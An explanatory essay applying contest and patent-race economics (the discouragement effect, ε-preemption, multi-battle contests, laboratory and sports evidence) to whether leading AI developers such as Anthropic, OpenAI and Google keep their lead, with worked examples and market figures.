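# Do leading AI developers keep their lead? Discouraged rivals, exit and concentration in costly research races

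## What race are AI developers in, and what would count as keeping the lead?

A research race is a competition in which firms pay to develop a technology before any of them knows who will succeed. Economists class such races as contests, meaning competitions in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. Election campaigns and lawsuits are also contests in this sense.

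A trailing firm, meaning one whose technology is worse than the leader's, may stop competing because it has become less likely to win, even if the prize and the cost of staying in haven't changed. Suppose three laboratories are level, the prize is worth $100 billion, and each must spend another $30 billion to stay in. A one-in-three chance of the prize is worth about $33 billion, so all three carry on. If one then pulls ahead and the others' chances fall to 22.5 percent each, each of those chances is worth only $22.5 billion, and a trailing laboratory that expects its rivals to keep going does better to stop. Economists call this fall in effort, which is usually largest on the trailing side, the discouragement effect.

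The companies that train the most capable AI models are in a race of this general kind. They train very large neural networks on text, code and images, then sell access to them as chat assistants or as services for other businesses. It is hard to say whether discouragement will keep these companies in their current order, partly because people who discuss "the AI race" mean different races and have different ideas of what counts as leading.

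### The cost of staying in and the cost of leaving

Training is the largest fixed cost for AI developers, meaning a cost that does not depend on how much they sell. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 included $2.38 billion for serving customers and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude, according to the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The cost of serving customers grows with each new customer, but a company with half of Anthropic's customers and the same ambitions would spend about as much on training, research and internal use.

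A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the race. Not all fixed costs are sunk. Researchers' salaries, for example, are fixed while a company is in the race but stop soon after it leaves. Anthropic would still have to pay for its cloud contracts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company will pay Google $111 billion for computing "regardless of actual usage". Developers sign such contracts because they must book much of their capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*.

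Sunk costs are a reason for a firm to stay out of a race, but once it has committed they should make no difference, since it owes the money whether it continues or quits. In the two-stage laboratory contest of *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), theory predicted that second-stage bids would not depend on what players had already spent. But players who had spent more bid more in the second stage and were less likely to drop out, especially if they were behind.

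An AI developer exits the race when it stops training models meant to match the best, even if it stays in the AI business. For example, Meta would exit if it stopped training its own models and ran its Muse assistant on one licensed from Google, though its users might not notice the change.

A firm's incentive to leave the race depends on its outside option, which is what it could earn from its assets after leaving. Chips are the obvious asset because rivals will rent them. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm, itself a competitor, up to $120.5 billion for computing over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The rent should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. A company can rent out some of its chips without leaving the race, since it can still train models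 on the rest. But every chip it keeps for training costs it the rent that a rival would have paid. A trailing firm therefore loses less by giving up when the market for computing is strong.

### A race with a finishing line and a race without end

Economists have modelled two different kinds of race. The first has a finishing line. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players competing for a single indivisible prize, which goes to whoever finishes first. It shows that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if there were no rival, and that when the rival does affect the winner's effort, this happens only in the first stage. This is an extreme form of discouragement, in which the loser effectively gives up early.

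The second race has no finish line. In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004), two firms innovate repeatedly, and the lead at any moment is how many more innovations one firm has made than the other. Hörner found that competition is not generally hardest when the two are close. A firm may invest when it is well ahead, to put the lead beyond reach, or when it is behind, to get the lead back.

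A recent model built with AI companies in mind also has no finishing line. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when profit-seeking developers would slow down to avoid a shared disaster, so they need to describe how developers earn money along the way. A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0. Its profit therefore rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The ratio of the leader's profit to the follower's is exp((α + β) × gap), where the gap is the difference between their capabilities. If α + β equals 1, the leader earns about 1.6 times as much as the follower when the gap is half a unit, and about 7.4 times as much when it is two units. The follower's profit shrinks as the leader advances, but it never reaches zero and can grow again. The model describes the course of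 AI competition better than its costs, because it treats development as free, which means no firm ever has a reason to leave.

The AI business today looks like the endless kind of race. Customers pay for whichever model suits them now, and they can choose again with each new generation. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive (draft prospectus, quoted in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*). A developer that loses one round loses sales but can still compete in the next.

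Yet some of the people running these companies expect something closer to a finishing line. They think AI systems will at some point do the research that produces better AI systems, and that the first company to reach that point will then improve too fast for the others to keep up. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop". Mowshowitz reads it as the core of the company's business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A prospectus promotes a company as well as listing its risks, so Anthropic's is weak evidence about whether such a prize exists. It is better evidence about what the company is planning for, and plans drive spending. A trailing firm should be more discouraged by the same gap if it thinks the finishing line is close, because it won't expect another round in which to recover.

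The two pictures are ends of a scale, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes with a single parameter for how much the prize depends on arriving early. At zero, the prize is a lottery in which arrival dates don't matter. At very high values, the first to arrive almost certainly takes everything. At an intermediate value, a laboratory with a year's lead over two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, and each rival has a 22.5 percent chance. These are the odds in the $100 billion example. If all three were level, each would have a one-third chance.

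### The developers at the front in December 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains general AI models close to the best available at the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on December 3 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google sells the Gemini 4 family. Meta launched Muse Wonder in October, and the head of its AI laboratory called the new models "true frontier models" in an interview for *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). The strongest Chinese developers mostly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best of these, roughly three months behind the closed models on Raschka's measure, and DeepSeek and Baidu publish weights too. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison,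 2026) noted in October that no open-weight model had ever scored so well against the frontier.

### Concentration and plateau

If trailing firms give up, the market might become more concentrated, and progress might plateau. Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. A plateau is a long period in which the best available product improves slowly because few firms have reason to improve it faster.

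Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares in percent. With three firms at 50, 30 and 20 percent, the squares are 2,500, 900 and 400, and the index is 3,800. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. If the smallest of the three firms leaves and its customers split between the other two in proportion to their size, the shares become 62.5 and 37.5 percent and the index rises to about 5,300.

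Because the index squares each firm's market share, big firms get most of the weight and a large number of tiny entrants barely changes it. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, but still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. It also notes that data on market shares are hard to get. Any index figure for AI models therefore relies on guesses about those shares.

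The index also doesn't show which firm leads. If the firms with 50 and 30 percent trade places, it stays at 3,800, so a market can be very concentrated while its leader changes every year. Leader persistence means that the same firm or the same small group stays in front over several product generations. It is separate from concentration, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Progress can also continue when the market is concentrated in a few firms. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80 percent on the OECD's index, and the models kept improving. In theory, though, fast progress with few firms may not last. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) studied endless races and found that small changes in a theoretical model's parameters determine whether rivals keep competing or the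 market settles into entrenched leadership with less total research. In laboratory experiments with people, most versions of the race moved towards entrenched leadership.

### Three meanings of leadership

"Keeping the lead" can mean having the best model, having the largest revenue, or staying in the leading group. Developers meet one of these definitions but not another often enough that a forecast has to specify which one it uses.

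Even in the race for the best model, which sounds like the simplest of these, the leader depends on the test. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were tied on the research group Epoch AI's index in late November 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A week later, Raschka ranked Anthropic alone in first place, using a different index from the firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* put the company's own model 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost. OpenAI picked that comparison, so it deserves less weight than the two independent indices. Still, as the cost figure suggests, rankings by quality alone and by quality for the money can have different winners.

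Revenue is easier to count, at least for companies that sell little besides AI. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so revenue comparisons are usually between Anthropic and OpenAI. Analysts generally use the run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Parekh put Anthropic's at $81 billion in late November, with OpenAI heading for about $70 billion.

A year earlier, OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic but had just lost its lead in model performance. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 outscored OpenAI's newest model within weeks of its release (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*), and OpenAI rushed out a successor on December 11. Over 2025 as a whole, OpenAI still took in nearly $3 for every dollar that Anthropic did, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap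 With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

Anthropic then took the revenue lead as well, outselling OpenAI for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Its run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI's was just over $40 billion in late August, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). In the third quarter the mismatch between model quality and revenue reversed. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had gone through a rough patch relative to its rivals', yet the company booked $16.8 billion, while OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion implied some $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45 percent over the quarter, which he attributes partly to the models. Sales seem to follow quality with a delay,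 which would explain why a company can keep its revenue lead for a while after its models fall behind.

Staying in the leading group is a looser test than keeping first place. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the main Artificial Analysis index in November. Google lost first place but stayed in the leading group. The OECD defines this group by price as well as quality, counting developers that offer the best performance available at one or more price levels. The number of such developers rose from two to eight in three years, although each typically kept its place for only a few months.

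Whether some developers belong to such a group depends on where its boundary is drawn. Meta supplied its own benchmark results in October, and Fried pointed out that independent tests had not yet confirmed them. For open-weight developers, membership depends on how many months behind they can be and still count. On Raschka's figures, a four-month limit would include Moonshot but exclude Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open-weight model, and a two-month limit would exclude both.

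## When does a small lead make a rival give up?

The trailing laboratories in the $100 billion example each had a fixed 22.5 percent chance of the prize. In a real race, a laboratory's chance would depend on how much it spent and how the leader responded, so a trailing firm has to guess whether the leader would match any extra effort. Economists began to model this problem in the early 1980s. In some models the rival quits as soon as it is behind, while in others it stays but slackens, or even works harder than the leader. The results depend on a few assumptions about how research works and when it pays.

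### A head start that ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race in which the smallest head start is decisive. Two firms want a patent worth V. Each pays c per month while it does research and can't go faster by paying more. Its chance of making the discovery in any month grows with its experience, the time it has already spent on the problem. A month of research costs more than its expected return at first, and less later.

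The two further assumptions that matter most are that a firm alone in the race would expect a profit, and that two firms would both expect a loss if they both carried on until one succeeded. Under these conditions, the firm that starts first stays in and the other drops out at once, however small the head start. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the symbol mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small amount.

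This follows from reasoning backwards from late in the race. Once a firm has enough experience, it can expect to break even against a rival that never leaves. The early starter is always ahead, so it reaches that point first. It then has no reason to quit, so the late starter, which would still lose money by continuing, does. Both firms can foresee this, and since the late starter's research would run at a loss until it left, it does best to leave immediately. If it could bind itself to stay whatever its losses, it could reverse their positions, because the leader would then be the one facing a loss. Fudenberg and colleagues rule out such threats because the late starter would not want to carry them out when the time came.

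In this model, the late starter quits even though discovery is random and, if it stayed, its chance of being first could be almost as good as the leader's. It quits because both firms gain experience at the same speed, so it can never become the favourite.

High costs matter because they mean two firms cannot both profit from staying in the race to the end. If research were cheap enough that they could, the follower would stay, and a small head start would not decide the race.

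In Harris and Vickers's 1985 race, firms can choose how fast to go. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) sets out the argument in full. Two players start at given distances from a finishing line and take turns spending money to advance, moving further the more they spend. A player close enough to the line can reach it in one move for less than the prize is worth. If only one player is that close, the other has no reason to keep spending, because its rival will finish on the next turn. Repeating this reasoning step by step back from the line divides the possible positions into "safety zones", where one player proceeds at its own pace and the other spends nothing, and "trigger zones", where whoever moves first jumps into safety. As the time between moves shrinks, the trigger zones vanish, and the two players almost never compete.

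A player can be ahead in this race because it is closer to the finish line, values the prize more, is more patient or gets more progress for its money. Suppose that progress grows with the square root of spending and that both players are equally patient. Under Vickers's formula, a player that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish line and still make the rival give up. Vickers argues that a monopolist defending its market will often value a patent more than a newcomer does. By the same logic, an AI developer with a large older business to protect might outlast a rival with better models.

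### When luck can close the gap

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which chance affects every step. More effort makes a firm likely to complete the next stage sooner, but a firm that makes less effort can still complete it first. In the model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows.

Vickers's thesis contains two races of this kind. He solves one exactly, a tug-of-war in which a player wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. With a one-stage lead, the leader works as hard as it did when the players were tied, and the follower works half as hard. At a gap of two stages, the leader's effort is half what it was in the tie and the follower's is an eighth. At three stages, the figures are an eighth and a sixty-fourth. A player n stages ahead wins the next stage with probability 2^n/(1 + 2^n), which is 67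 percent for a one-stage lead, 80 percent for two and 89 percent for three. A lead therefore tends to grow, even though both players work less hard than in the tie once it reaches two stages.

In the other race, the winner is the first to complete a set number of stages, and Vickers calculated approximate efforts for up to three stages. When both firms have one stage left, each works at a rate of 0.667 times the value of the prize. If one firm has one stage left and its rival has two, the rates are 0.378 for the leader and 0.250 for the rival, and the leader wins about 80 percent of the time. If the rival has three stages left, the rates fall to 0.170 and 0.069. One firm has a single stage left in all three cases, and it slows down only because its rival is further back.

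*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race. The leader does more research than the follower, and both do more if the follower catches up. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) also finds, in a laboratory experiment simulating a patent race, that average effort was highest among tied players.

No firm drops out of either of Vickers's two races with chance. He assumes that the cost of research rises with the square of effort, so a very small effort costs almost nothing and a trailing firm always finds some effort worthwhile. A trailing firm would have a reason to drop out if it also had to pay a fixed cost to stay in the race.

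### A best-of-three contest, worked through

Two firms play up to three rounds, and the first to win two rounds gets a prize worth 1. In each round they choose their spending at the same time. A firm that spends x while its rival spends y wins the round with probability x/(x + y). Neither gets its money back.

A firm's effort depends on its stake in the round, meaning how much better off it will be if it wins the round than if it loses. A firm with stake a chooses x to make a·x/(x + y) − x as large as possible. It stops adding money when the last unit spent brings in exactly one unit of expected gain, which happens when a·y/(x + y)² = 1. For a rival with stake b, the condition is b·x/(x + y)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives x/y = a/b, so the firms spend in proportion to their stakes. Putting that back into the conditions gives

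x = a²b/(a + b)² and y = ab²/(a + b)².

The firm with stake a wins the round with probability a/(a + b), and its expected gain, net of effort, is a³/(a + b)². Both formulas are special cases of those in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026).

The contest has to be solved backwards from the last round, because the stakes in each round depend on the value of reaching the next. At 1–1, the winner of the round gets the prize, worth 1, and the loser gets nothing, so each firm's stake is 1. Each firm spends 1/4 and has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

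At 1–0 the leader gets 1 if it wins the round. If it loses, the score is 1–1 and its prospects are worth 1/4, so its stake is 3/4. The trailing firm gets prospects worth 1/4 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its stake is 1/4. The leader therefore spends (3/4)² × 1/4 = 9/64, and the trailing firm spends 3/4 × (1/4)² = 3/64. At this score the trailing firm's prospects are worth (1/4)³ = 1/64. The leader's are worth (3/4)³ plus the 1/4 it would still have after losing the round, or 43/64.

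At 0–0, winning the round gives a firm a position worth 43/64 instead of 1/64, so each firm's stake is 42/64, or 21/32. Because the stakes are equal, each firm spends a quarter of its stake, or 21/128.

| Score | Stakes | Spending in the round | Value of prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 21/32 each | 21/128 each | 23/128 each |
| 1–0 | leader 3/4, trailing firm 1/4 | leader 9/64, trailing firm 3/64 | leader 43/64, trailing firm 1/64 |
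| 1–1 | 1 each | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |

The trailing firm's expected gain is only 1/64 because competition makes it spend nearly as much as it expects to win. It has a one-in-four chance of levelling the score and then an even chance in the last round, so its chance of taking the prize is one in eight, which is worth 8/64. It spends 3/64 in the second round and, one time in four, a further 1/4 in the third, which adds 4/64 on average. Its expected spending is therefore 7/64.

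If the trailing firm must pay a fee of more than 1/64 to play the second round, it quits and the leader collects the prize without further effort. Both firms know this at the start, so the first round decides the contest. Each firm's stake in that round rises to 1, and each spends 1/4, about 50 percent more than without the fee. Expected spending over the whole contest still falls, from 41/64 to 1/2, because neither firm spends anything after the first round. One model by Fudenberg and colleagues likewise produces a burst of research followed by a monopoly.

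A fee can end this kind of contest even if it is small relative to the prize. If the prize were $100 billion, a fee of about $1.6 billion would be enough to make the trailing firm leave, even though its chance of winning is nominally worth $12.5 billion. If both firms had to pay the fee in every round they played, about $1.3 billion would be enough, because a trailing firm that drew level would have to pay again. Anthropic's computing bill for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 was more than three times the $1.6 billion fee. Part of that bill is effort, which a company can cut without leaving, and it isn't clear how much a developer must pay merely to stay in contention.

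### Why one round is different

Economists often make a similar argument about single-round contests. When one side is stronger, the weaker side tries less, the stronger side can relax, and total effort falls. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, checked this argument against the standard models and found no robust basis for it, with only one commonly used model fitting it exactly.

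Whether inequality reduces total effort depends partly on what "more unequal" means. In one round with the same rule for winning, where the two sides value the prize at a and b, the two efforts above add up to ab/(a + b). If both sides value the prize at 1, total effort is 1/2. If one side's valuation rises to 3, total effort rises to 3/4. But if both sides valued the prize at 2, which is the unequal pair's average, total effort would be 1. Inequality therefore appears to raise effort in the first comparison and lower it in the second. Drugov and Ryvkin also give an example in which players differ only in relative ability and total effort rises as the difference widens, because the stronger player adds more effort than the weaker one cuts.

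In a contest with several rounds, the score alone can make the stakes unequal, even though the prize and the firms' abilities stay the same. At 1–0 the leader risks only part of its position, because it will still be level if it loses the next round. The trailing firm can gain little, because a win only brings it level. Both stakes are lower than at 1–1, so both firms spend less than they would at that score. Compared with 0–0, the leader's stake is slightly higher, but the trailing firm's is less than half as large, and total spending in the round falls from 21/64 to 12/64.

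How far the trailing firm's effort drops depends on how much luck there is in each round. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) solves the case with no luck, where the higher spender always wins the round. If the two sides value the final prize equally and start level, together they spend its full value, on average, in the first round. The loser of that round then gives up, even when it needs only one more win than the leader. Drawing level would be worth nothing to it, because it would then expect to spend as much in the next round as it could expect to win.

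### What keeps a trailing firm in

A follower has more reason to stay if it can leapfrog the leader, which is impossible in the ε-preemption race. Fudenberg and colleagues make leapfrogging possible by splitting research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patentable product. A less experienced firm may get lucky and make the preliminary invention first. Its chance of winning then jumps above its rival's, perhaps by enough to make the former leader quit. Depending on the costs and the chances of success, the follower may drop out at the start, stay until a certain date, or stay until somebody wins.

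A follower can also overtake a leader that learns of its progress too late. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In each period a firm can take one step, or take two at more than double the cost. A firm one step behind will sometimes take two, hoping that the leader takes only one. A firm two steps behind drops out, even if the prize is larger. The shorter the delay, the smaller the gap at which the follower gives up. Keeping unfinished work secret can therefore help a trailing firm by giving the leader less time to react.

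Deng and colleagues show that total effort also depends on whether leads last. In most of the contests economists study, only the number of wins and losses matters, so an early win helps for the rest of the contest. They prove that total effort in such contests stays below the value of the prize by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero, however long the contest is. This holds even in a tug-of-war, where the trailing side can always come back in principle. But if the winner must take K rounds in a row, one defeat wipes out a lead, and total effort approaches the full value of the prize as K grows. A tug-of-war that sometimes resets to level at random can also keep both sides fighting.

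Deng and colleagues suggest that competition over emerging technologies can work this way. Among AI developers, whether a small lead makes rivals give up depends largely on how much of the leader's advantage carries over from one generation of models to the next. If most of it does, the race is closer to the best-of-three contest, but if developers start a new generation nearly level, last year's loser has little reason to give up.

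Trailing firms also keep competing when they can win something before the race ends. The simplest races award nothing until the end, but Konrad and Kovenock add a small prize for each round. Suppose that the final prize is worth 100 to both sides and each round is worth 10. When the sides are level, they spend 110 between them on average. When one side is a single win ahead, the trailing side competes only for the 10, while the leader also has its lead to protect and so values the round at 110. The trailing side then spends nothing about nine times in ten and wins the round less than 5 percent of the time, and average total spending falls to about 5.5. When the gap is two wins or more, a single round no longer changes either side's prospects for the final prize, so both compete only for the 10. Average total spending rises to 10, and each side has an even chance of winning the round.

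For AI developers, the sales from each generation of models are prizes of this kind. Whether they keep a trailing firm in the race depends on how much revenue is left after the cost of competing for it. In Konrad and Kovenock's contest nothing is left, because the two sides together spend an average of 10 to win a prize of 10, so even a tiny fee would drive the trailing side out. The trailing side does better when luck affects each round. If every round of the best-of-three contest carries a prize of 0.1, the trailing firm's expected payoff at 1–0 rises from about 0.016 to 0.037, and it can afford a fee more than twice as large.

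Accumulated knowledge can reverse the pattern of effort. In Harris and Vickers's races with chance, a firm that has spent a year on a stage without completing it is no closer to finishing than one that has just started. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, drops that assumption. In his model, a firm makes the discovery at the rate λu + γz^ψ, where u is its current effort and z is its stock of knowledge from past effort. The parameters λ, γ and ψ set how much each counts.

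As the race goes on, the follower eventually works harder than the leader. The leader already knows enough to have a good chance of success, so it has less to gain from more work. Early in the race, the follower may still work less if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last. Doraszelski's example is the sequencing of the human genome. After Celera Genomics entered the race from behind in 1998, the Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. By his account, Celera still finished a draft first, in 2000.

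Firms also accumulate experience in the ε-preemption race, but the follower can do research at only one speed, so it cannot narrow the gap. In Doraszelski's model the follower can narrow it. His model also has no running costs, so a firm that does no research pays nothing and may still make the discovery with the knowledge it has. His result is therefore a reason to expect trailing firms to work hard while they stay in the race, but less reason to expect them to stay when staying is expensive.

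Knowledge may also spill over to a trailing firm from its rivals, contrary to the assumption that a firm advances only through its own research. Suppose that after the first round of the best-of-three contest there is a 50 percent chance that the loser learns what the winner learned, which makes the score 1–1. The loser's prospects are then worth half of 1/4 plus half of 1/64, or 17/128 of the prize, more than eight times what they were without the spillover. But winning the first round is now worth only half as much, so both firms spend half as much on it. Spillovers therefore keep trailing firms in the race partly by making the lead less valuable. A leader may even choose to share its results with the follower, as in the licensing that Grossman and Shapiro also considered.

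A rival's success can encourage a firm that wasn't sure the goal could be reached. In the races discussed so far, every firm knows from the start that the goal is possible. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new kind of AI system is possible, and a 40 percent chance that it would build the system first if so. Its overall chance is 8 percent. A rival then demonstrates a part of the system that nobody could have built unless the whole were possible. The laboratory is now behind, and its chance of being first if the system is possible falls from 40 percent to, say, 22.5 percent. But it now knows the system is possible, so its overall chance is also 22.5 percent, nearly triple what it was, and it has more reason to invest.

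A follower has reason to stay in the race only if it could still succeed before the leader does. Vickers found that fewer firms compete when their luck is more closely linked. If two laboratories are trying the same method, and it will work for either at the same stage of the research, the one behind has little chance of succeeding first.

A trailing firm may do better by switching to a riskier method, even one with a lower average return. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) adds the option to gamble to the steady-progress races. Both firms pay a running cost while they stay in, and in the basic version only the firm in front can win the prize. The follower always gambles, however poor the average return, until it falls so far behind that it quits. Steady work would keep it the same distance behind, while a lucky gamble could put it in front. If the gamble fails, the firm can limit its losses by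 quitting.

The follower tolerates a wider gap when the prize is larger relative to the running cost. If the gamble's outcome becomes almost certain, the tolerable gap shrinks to nothing and the follower quits at once, as in the ε-preemption race. If the risky method is slightly better on average than the steady one, the leader also switches to it when the follower is close to quitting, to try to push the follower out. A trailing developer's sudden bet on an unproven method may be a sign that it is close to leaving, even if the bet is its best move.

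## Do people and firms slacken when they fall behind?

In races run as laboratory experiments, people usually try less hard when they fall behind, but many carry on when a player who cared only about money would stop. The evidence from sport and online competitions is more mixed, and the few studies of firms disagree. Much of the disagreement arises because an early lead still counts in the next round of some contests but not others.

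### Races where every step counts

Kassab and Xie's patent race, in which tied players tried hardest, is a close test of the theory that even a small lead can end a race. Two players competed to collect 16 points of knowledge, and the winner got five Canadian dollars. In each round a player could buy nothing, one point for 5 cents or two points for 20 cents. If both bought something, each got an extra point free, as a spillover. Their progress did not depend on luck.

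In theory, tied players buy two points every round. A player who is two or more points behind buys nothing, and the leader then buys one point at a time, which is cheaper. Over 470 races, the 94 participants bought an average of about 1.7 points a round when tied, 1.5 when ahead and 0.9 when behind. Trailing players therefore cut their effort roughly in half instead of quitting. Continuing rarely helped them, since players who started two or four points ahead won about 95 percent of the time.

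Trailing players became less persistent with experience. Each participant played five long races and five short ones, and half the participants played the long races first. In that group, the average number of points trailing players bought per round fell from 1.10 in the long races to 0.95 in the short ones. In the group that played the short races first, it fell from 0.97 in the short races to 0.59 in the long ones.

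Spillovers seemed to encourage trailing players to keep investing. These players bought about one point more after a round with a spillover than after one without. But a spillover happened only if both players had just invested, so part of this difference may only reflect which players were persistent and which had already given up.

An older experiment gave the theory less support. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model of a race with uncertain progress, in which the leader should make more effort than the follower. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not come closer to a monopoly as the gap widened.

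### Races that one lucky attempt can turn around

In some contests the trailing side tries harder than the leader. In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) paired 96 students at Purdue University in contests of ten rounds. In each round a student could pay $1 to draw a random score, and whoever had the highest single score at the end won $10. In half the contests, both players could see the best score so far.

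The table shows how often players paid for a draw when they could see the best score.

| Round | Best score 15 or less: leader | Best score 15 or less: follower | Best score above 15: leader | Best score above 15: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 70% | 15% | 56% |
| 6 | 21% | 48% | 4% | 37% |
| 10 | 20% | 63% | 6% | 39% |

Followers drew more often than leaders in every case. A follower can take first place with one good draw, however poor its earlier ones were, while a leader gains from another draw only if it beats its own winning score.

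Players were still discouraged, but by a high best score and not by the distance between them. Both sides drew less often as the best score rose. In the last round, a draw has a one-in-ten chance of beating a score of 18.4, so if the leader has stopped, it is worth exactly the $1 it costs. Above that score, a follower who cares only about money should stop too. Followers again drew more often than predicted. When the best score was above 15 in the last round, they drew 39 percent of the time instead of 21 percent.

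Showing the best score cut the average number of draws per contest from 8.50 to 7.54. With another 172 students, in groups of four, it cut the average from 18.83 to 14.93. In these larger groups, followers drew more if a separate task had shown that they let money already spent influence their decisions. Players in the two-stage laboratory contest described earlier seemed to do the same.

### The same players with and without a lasting lead

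In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) varied whether a lead from the first stage of a contest carried over to the second, and kept the rest of the contest much the same. Each of their 96 students in Zurich played a series of two-stage contests, choosing an effort between 0 and 55 at each stage. A player's result in each stage was this effort plus a random number. In one version, a single prize of 300 points went to the player with the higher total over both stages. In another, each stage had its own prize of 150 points, and first-stage results did not count in the second stage.

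Luck helped decide who led after the first stage, so Klein and Schmutzler could compare leaders with trailing players who had made the same effort. In theory, the two should also make equal efforts in the second stage of either version. When the contest started afresh, trailing players put in about six units more than leaders. When the lead carried over, they put in about two units less. Klein and Schmutzler call these the revenge effect and the intimidation effect.

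Trailing players' responses varied widely around that average. When the lead carried over, 24 percent of them made no effort in the second stage and 23 percent made the maximum effort. Their choice was strongly related to the size of the gap. In the half of cases where the gap was larger, around 40 percent made no effort and slightly under 20 percent made the maximum effort. In the half where it was smaller, fewer than 10 percent made no effort and around 30 percent made the maximum effort.

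Klein and Schmutzler suggest that players differ in how much they enjoy winning for its own sake. A player who enjoys it enough responds to falling behind by trying as hard as possible, while another may decide that the prize isn't worth the effort and quit. The average response across many rivals is therefore a poor guide to what any one of them will do.

### Golfers, basketball teams and data scientists

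The best-known evidence of discouragement outside the laboratory comes from golf. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods. When he played, his rivals took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the tournament. The effect varied with how well Woods was playing, and Brown found no evidence that media attention or riskier play explained it. According to Kellogg Insight, a business-school magazine, she concluded that rivals tried less hard when they thought Woods was sure to win.

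The finding has not held up well. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated Brown's analysis with similar data. For highly ranked golfers in the first round, they found a penalty of 0.87 strokes, larger than Brown's 0.60, but it fell to 0.68 when they added tournaments Brown had left out. Over whole tournaments the penalty was 1.1 strokes. The standard error was also about 1.1 once they allowed for golfers in the same tournament facing the same conditions, so the effect could easily be due to chance.

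Babington and colleagues then looked at Annika Sörenstam in women's golf, and Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn in alpine skiing. They found no reliable sign that any of these dominant athletes made highly ranked rivals perform worse. They also cite a study by Guryan and colleagues, in which golfers paired with Woods played no worse than usual. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a discouragement effect as large as Brown's. Golfers who can't catch the favourite also have other prizes to play for. On the men's American tour, second place pays 60 percent as much as first.

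In basketball, a small deficit may even help. Berger and Pope (2011), in *Can Losing Lead to Winning?*, analysed more than 18,000 professional games and found that teams one point behind at half-time won more often than teams one point ahead, and about six percentage points more often than expected. Their 2009 draft also covered 45,000 college games, where the effect was about two percentage points. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who was sceptical of some details, pointed out in *More on the question of whether it's better to be one point behind at halftime* (2009) that the professional figure compares trailing teams with a model's predictions, not with the teams that were ahead.

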